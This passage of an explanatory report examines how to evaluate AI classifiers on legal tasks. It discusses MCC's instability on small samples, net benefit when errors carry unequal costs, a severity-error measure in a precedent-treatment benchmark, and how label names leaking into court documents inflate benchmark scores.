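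Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that MCC is undefined for 4n of the possible confusion matrices with n cases, which is 80 of 1,771 when n is 20. That share is small, but the possible matrices are not equally likely. If a court finds a violation in 98% of its judgments against a state, a random sample of 20 will contain only violations about two times in three, leaving MCC undefined.

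Briscoe and colleagues suggest stabilizing a small group's confusion matrix by adding counts from a larger reference group. For a court, that could mean adding some of the program's results on all states to its results on one state. The method assumes that the program makes similar mistakes in both groups, but a study comparing states would need to test whether it does.

### Mistakes that cost different amounts

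MCC's formula fixes the relative weight of the two kinds of mistake. For the program with 100 human rights cases, one more missed violation lowers MCC from 0.416 to 0.395, while one more missed non-violation instead lowers it to 0.373, so a missed non-violation counts about twice as much. The two would count the same under accuracy, and the missed non-violation would count four times as much under balanced accuracy. Nobody chose the factor of two, which follows from the totals in the table and would be different on another docket.

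Lawyers have reasons to weigh some mistakes more heavily than others. If a legal aid office overlooks a strong claim, the applicant may lose the case, while a false alarm wastes an hour of reading. Criminal courts treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal.

Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures and object that MCC, like the other classification measures, leaves out the costs of each mistake. They recommend including a measure such as net benefit:

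net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the lowest probability at which a person would be willing to act. A t of 0.1 means accepting up to nine false alarms for each case found, so each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a case found.

Models C and D show how much this can change. Suppose a scholar wants to collect non-violations from the 14,910 Strasbourg cases, so "no violation" is now the positive class. The last two columns give net benefit before dividing by N.

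| | Non-violations found | False alarms | If a find is worth 9 false alarms | If a find is worth 1 false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | 2,751 | 12,159 | 1,400 | −9,408 |
| Model C | 2,063 | 3,040 | 1,725 | −977 |
| Model D | 1,238 | 365 | 1,197 | 873 |

Model D has the higher MCC, but model C is the better choice when a find is worth between about 3 and 13 false alarms. If a find is worth more than that, the scholar does better to read everything.

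Someone must choose t to calculate net benefit, and people may disagree about the choice. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable values of t. In their example, a program underestimated the risk that ovarian tumours were malignant. Correcting its estimates made the probabilities more accurate but worsened MCC at the 10% cut-off.

### Which precedents are still good law?

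The harm from the two kinds of error is especially uneven when a program checks precedents. A lawyer who relies on an overruled decision may lose the case, but a needless warning only means rereading the decision.

*Validate Your Authority*, the benchmark on how later decisions treat earlier ones, contains 239 citations. Of these, 156 carry the label "limited or distinguished", meaning that the later court narrowed the precedent or found that it did not apply. A classifier that always gave that label would be right 65% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model on the five broad labels, reached 79.1%.

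On the finer set of labels, GPT-5-mini was best with 67.7%. According to the paper's text, it never got seven of the fifteen labels right, but the detailed results list seventeen labels, six of them with a score of zero, and one of those six had no examples. The labels it never got right include "questioned by", with nine citations, and "reversed by", with two, which is too few for any score to show how well a model recognises a reversal.

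The benchmark adds a measure called Average Severity Error, the average distance between the model's label and the true one. The labels are scored 1 for a neutral citation, 2 for a noted conflict, 3 for "limited or distinguished", 4 for "criticized or questioned" and 5 for an invalidated precedent. Unlike MCC, the measure penalizes confusing an invalidated precedent with a neutral citation far more than confusing two neighbouring labels.

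Ranking models by severity error instead of accuracy can change their order. GPT-5-mini had the highest accuracy on the finer labels, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower severity error, 0.38 against 0.43.

Severity error has two weaknesses of its own. It is symmetric, so calling an overruled precedent "distinguished" counts as much as the reverse, though only the first mistake leaves a lawyer relying on bad law. It also favours a constant rule that always gives the most common label, because that label is in the middle of the scale. When each answer is compared with the nearest acceptable label, always answering "limited or distinguished" would give an average error between 0.42 and 0.51 on the broad labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.39, and five of the benchmark's eight runs scored worse than 0.51. Severity error, like accuracy, therefore needs to be reported with the score of a constant rule.

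### When the answer is in the text

A confusion matrix counts right and wrong answers but doesn't show how the program found them. Ovcharov measured the effect of this limitation in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, whose labels come from the registries where courts publish their decisions. In the Dutch task described earlier, for example, the documents usually contain the names of the two labels.

Ovcharov wrote a keyword scan that uses no model. It returns the longest label name in the first 1,500 characters of the text, or the most common label if it finds none. On the Dutch task, the scan was right 96% of the time, against 50% for a rule that always gives the same label. Its kappa was 0.93, so its MCC must be at least as high. The scan is an excellent classifier by every measure in the earlier sections, even though it has no knowledge of law.

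The scan also reached 84% on the type of French court and 66% on the form of Polish judgments, against a baseline of 33% for each. No model beat it by more than about seven points on the Polish task, but the models seem to do more than search for the label name. When Ovcharov replaced the label names with a placeholder, the scan fell to 33% on that task, while the nine models still scored between 57% and 71%. In an earlier version of the paper, he had concluded that the models were only searching for the word, but he later withdrew that conclusion.

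The scan shows only that an answer is available, so a benchmark also needs the masked test to check whether a model depends on it. Across the six tasks where the scan beat the constant rule, masking significantly lowered accuracy in 39 of 54 model-task pairs. But on the French court types, the median model lost only about one point.

Leaked answers also hide differences between models, as they did on the Dutch task. Qwen3 235B and Mistral Large 3 each ranked first on one of two other tasks, but Claude Sonnet 5 beat them both after the names were removed.

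MCC also doesn't reveal errors in the scoring program. The first version of Ovcharov's program compared answers with label names written without accents, so it marked answers wrong when five of the seven models used correct Czech spelling in the Czech task. It reported accuracies between 0.3% and 74.8%, while the corrected range is 69.8% to 93.1%. A low MCC from the first version would have looked like poor performance by the models.

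Some of the true labels were also unusable. In the task on the form of French decisions, the registry had filed 165 documents under "other", but 112 of them were in substance ordinary judgments of the highest court. No model could have been expected to classify the 165 accurately, and none got more than 2.4% of them right.
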